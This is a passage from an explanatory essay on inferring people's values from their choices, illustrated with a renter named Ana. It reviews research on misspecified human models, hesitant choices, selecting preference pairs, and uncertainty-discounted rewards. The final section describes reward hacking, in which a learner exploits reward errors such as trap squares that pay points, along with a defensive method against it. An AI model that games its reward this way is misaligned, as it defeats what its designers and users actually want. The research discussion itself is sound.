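Their own results include two other exceptions. Underestimating β barely affected regret, but it increased the error in the reward values, which matters if the site wants to know how much Ana cares and not only which flat suits her best. A low guess can also lead a learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. When simulated people were very reliable at comparisons and poor at demonstrations, a learner that assumed a β of 1 for both did much worse at choosing which to ask for.

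### When the model itself is wrong

Setting β correctly won't help much if the person's errors don't look like noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour by altering the Bellman equation, which scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. They placed the simulated people in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

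If the learner knew exactly how a person was irrational, the irrationality often helped. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength, revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward. This behaviour revealed almost nothing, so the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and otherwise merged, so the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 50%.

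When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat these biases as noise, by assuming the logistic model with a β of 10, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. The wrong model harmed the learner's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a shortsighted person took a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one farther away, and the learner inferred that the larger one wasn't much better. Ana's site would likewise underrate the other flats if she booked the first decent one on the page without scrolling down.

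An approximate model of a person's bias was often good enough. Learners that knew the type of bias but not its strength, or that used the wrong formula for shortsightedness, usually did better than one that treated the person's mistakes as random. But the people in these tests were all simulated, and a developer studying real people doesn't start with a list of eight biases to choose from.

A mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the choice model still let a learner with unlimited data infer a reward that ranks courses of action correctly, or at least identifies the best ones. The logistic model is robust to at least moderate errors, while a model that assumes perfect choices is very fragile. Neither is robust to a wrong assumption about how much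 a person discounts the future or about how actions lead to outcomes. Ana's tram line is an example of the latter, because if the site is wrong about whether the tram will run, a better β won't correct its estimate.

### How small errors become large ones

No model of Ana will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in the worst case an almost perfect model can lead to a very wrong reward.

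Suppose Ana types in €1,137.42 as the highest rent she would pay. Suppose also that people who don't care about commuting choose exactly that figure unusually often, but otherwise behave as the site's model predicts. The model is almost perfectly accurate, because it is wrong about only that figure. But Ana's answer is strong evidence that she doesn't care about commuting, and the site fails to use it.

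This requires a quirk that happens to match the recorded answer, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also prove a more reassuring result. Under certain conditions, the average squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × the gap between the real and the assumed choice probabilities

The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of a choice's probability curves as the reward changes. The main condition is that c stays above zero, which rules out quirks like the one about €1,137.42.

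The logistic model meets this condition if reward differences are limited, but c falls quickly as preferences get stronger, and is 11 times smaller at a difference of 4 than at 1. For example, a few random picks distort the estimate of a strong preference much more than that of a weak one. The site's model of Ana is therefore most likely to be wrong about the things she feels strongly about.

In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward to infer was the pad's position. Players often crashed before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity, so a learner that assumed they were expert pilots would put the pad in the wrong place. As the team gradually shifted the learner's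 model from an expert pilot to a program trained to imitate the players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

This is encouraging, but Ana's values are more complicated than the position of a landing pad, which is a single number. The theory also assumes that only one reward fits the data, so it applies only after a developer has dealt with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

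### When the hard choices disappear

A developer who distrusts all these models may prefer to discard choices made with little conviction. This leaves gaps in the data, where the learner's estimates default to its initial assumptions.

When two flats differ only in rent, Ana answers at once and almost always takes the cheaper one, and the site correctly infers that €100 a month is worth 1 to her. But her mother is ill, and Ana finds every choice that involves living near her hard. The site shows her 60 pairs in which the flat near her mother costs more, 20 at each of three rent differences. She hesitates over all 60, and picks the flat near her mother 15 times when it costs €100 more, 10 times at €300, and 5 times at €500.

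Ana's answers balance at €300, and a learner that relied on them alone would infer that figure with any positive β. But the site also uses a prior, a starting assumption that Ana is probably similar to other renters, who value that district at about €50 a month, with a standard deviation of €100. The table shows the site's best estimate of what living near her mother is worth to her.

| Treatment of the 60 hesitant choices | Estimate per month |
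|---|---|
| Discard | €50 |
| β = 0.25 | €170 |
| Likelihood weight 0.25 | €220 |
| β = 0.5 | €240 |
| Same as her other choices (β = 1) | €280 |

If the site discards the 60 choices, it will infer that Ana would move away from her sick mother to save €60 a month. A low β has a milder form of this effect, because it gives less weight to her answers and more to the prior, which is based on other renters. Setting β too low is cautious only if the prior is harmless, and this one is not, because those renters' mothers live elsewhere.

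People are likely to hesitate when two strong values conflict, because the options are often nearly equal and people tend to put off close choices, as Dhar's students did. Filtering out hesitant choices therefore removes the ones that show how a person trades one value against another.

Removing inconsistent people can change the results too, though probably by less than the 18.6% of verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues reported.

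### Large margins or small ones

Developers of chatbots also select the comparisons they train on, usually to improve quality. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two popular selection rules. One keeps pairs with a large explicit margin, where a separate reward model scores one answer much higher than the other. The other keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, where the language model being trained assigns the two answers about equal probability, after an adjustment for length.

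The rules can conflict. If both margins are large, the first keeps the pair and the second drops it. Huang and colleagues combine the rules by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one. A pair gets a high score if the reward model rates one response clearly above the other and the language model hasn't learned that difference yet.

Using sizes also protects against some errors in the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 higher. Subtracting −5.5 from 6.2 would give 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and make this faulty pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting the sizes gives 0.7, which is below the average of about 1.3.

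The team trained two language models on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores, about 24,000, and compared them with models trained on a random 40%. The models trained on the selected pairs had length-corrected scores 2.5 and 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, and scored 4.7 and 7.1 points higher on Arena-Hard. In another test, training on 30,000 pairs selected from a larger generated set gave better results than training on a full dataset of about 60,000.

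The gains came from answers that are hard for the language model and easy for the judge. That is very different from a comparison that is hard for the person whose values the model is supposed to learn. A reward model judged the pairs and no people labelled them, so the experiment can't show what would happen to choices like Ana's. A rule that favours large explicit margins would tend to drop such choices, because the options are close. The benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, so a model could easily score well on them without having learned anything about trade-offs between rent and a sick parent.

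### Keeping several weights

One safeguard is to fit the choices several times with different weights and see which recommendations change. In Ana's case, the value of money stays the same however the hesitant choices are treated, while the value of living near her mother ranges from €50 to €280. Under every treatment, the site can recommend a flat near her mother that costs €30 more than a similar one elsewhere, and should advise against one that costs €400 more. If the flat costs €150 more, the recommendation depends on the weights. The cheaper flat is the better choice if the hesitant choices are discarded, and the flat near her mother is better under every other treatment.

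The site could also use the disagreement to decide what to ask next. It could show her those two flats again a few days later, or ask whether something is missing from the listing, such as how long it takes to reach her mother in an emergency. If she still hesitates, she may not have decided how much of her life to arrange around her mother's illness, and no choice of weight can settle that for her.

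However, a range of weights has to include some that could be right. If every version of the model leaves out her lean towards the familiar district, they will all give the same wrong answer.

### Acting on uncertain rewards

Sometimes a learner has to act before it can ask. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes lowering the score of actions whose value is in doubt. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward instead of doing what people wanted. The method scores each action as

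average estimated value / (1 + k × uncertainty)

The parameter k sets how strongly uncertainty lowers an action's score. The uncertainty combines disagreement among several copies of the learner with disagreement among annotators. When k is 1, an action worth 3 with an uncertainty of 1 gets a score of 1.5, so the system ranks it below an action worth 2 with no uncertainty.

Singha tested this in a simulated grid of 100 squares, with a goal worth 10 points and three trap squares that gave points even though the designer wanted the learner to avoid them. Over the last 100 runs, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times and the cautious learner 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. The cautious learner's average reward was also lower, at 1.2 compared with 166. Singha explains that a low figure is intended, because the traps inflate the reward. But 1.2 is also far below the 10 points for the goal,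 so it is little evidence that the cautious learner regularly did what the designer wanted.

The annotators in this test were simulated. The method also assumes that errors in the reward are largest where uncertainty is high. This assumption fails if everyone makes the same mistake. If no annotator notices the nightclub below a flat, they will all agree on the flat's value, and the formula won't discount it.

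The formula can also go wrong for Ana. The five estimates in the table of hesitant choices average €192 a month, with a standard deviation of €89. If the flat near her mother costs €150 a month more than another, it is still the better choice going by that average. But with values in units of €100 and k at 1, the formula reduces its advantage from 1.92 to 1.02, which is less than the certain saving of 1.5 on rent. The site would again recommend the cheaper flat, this time because the formula penalises uncertainty.

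This ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change Ana's predicted choices. But subtracting 2 from both values would reverse the ranking, with scores of −0.04 for the flat near her mother and −0.5 for the cheaper one. Dividing a negative number by more than 1 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty raises the score of an option with a negative value. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for actions with a positive value. A developer who learns rewards from choices would have to set a meaningful zero before using these scores.

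A rental site would respond more safely to the disagreement by showing Ana both flats, stating the difference in rent and the distance to her mother, and keeping the list in the same order until she answers.
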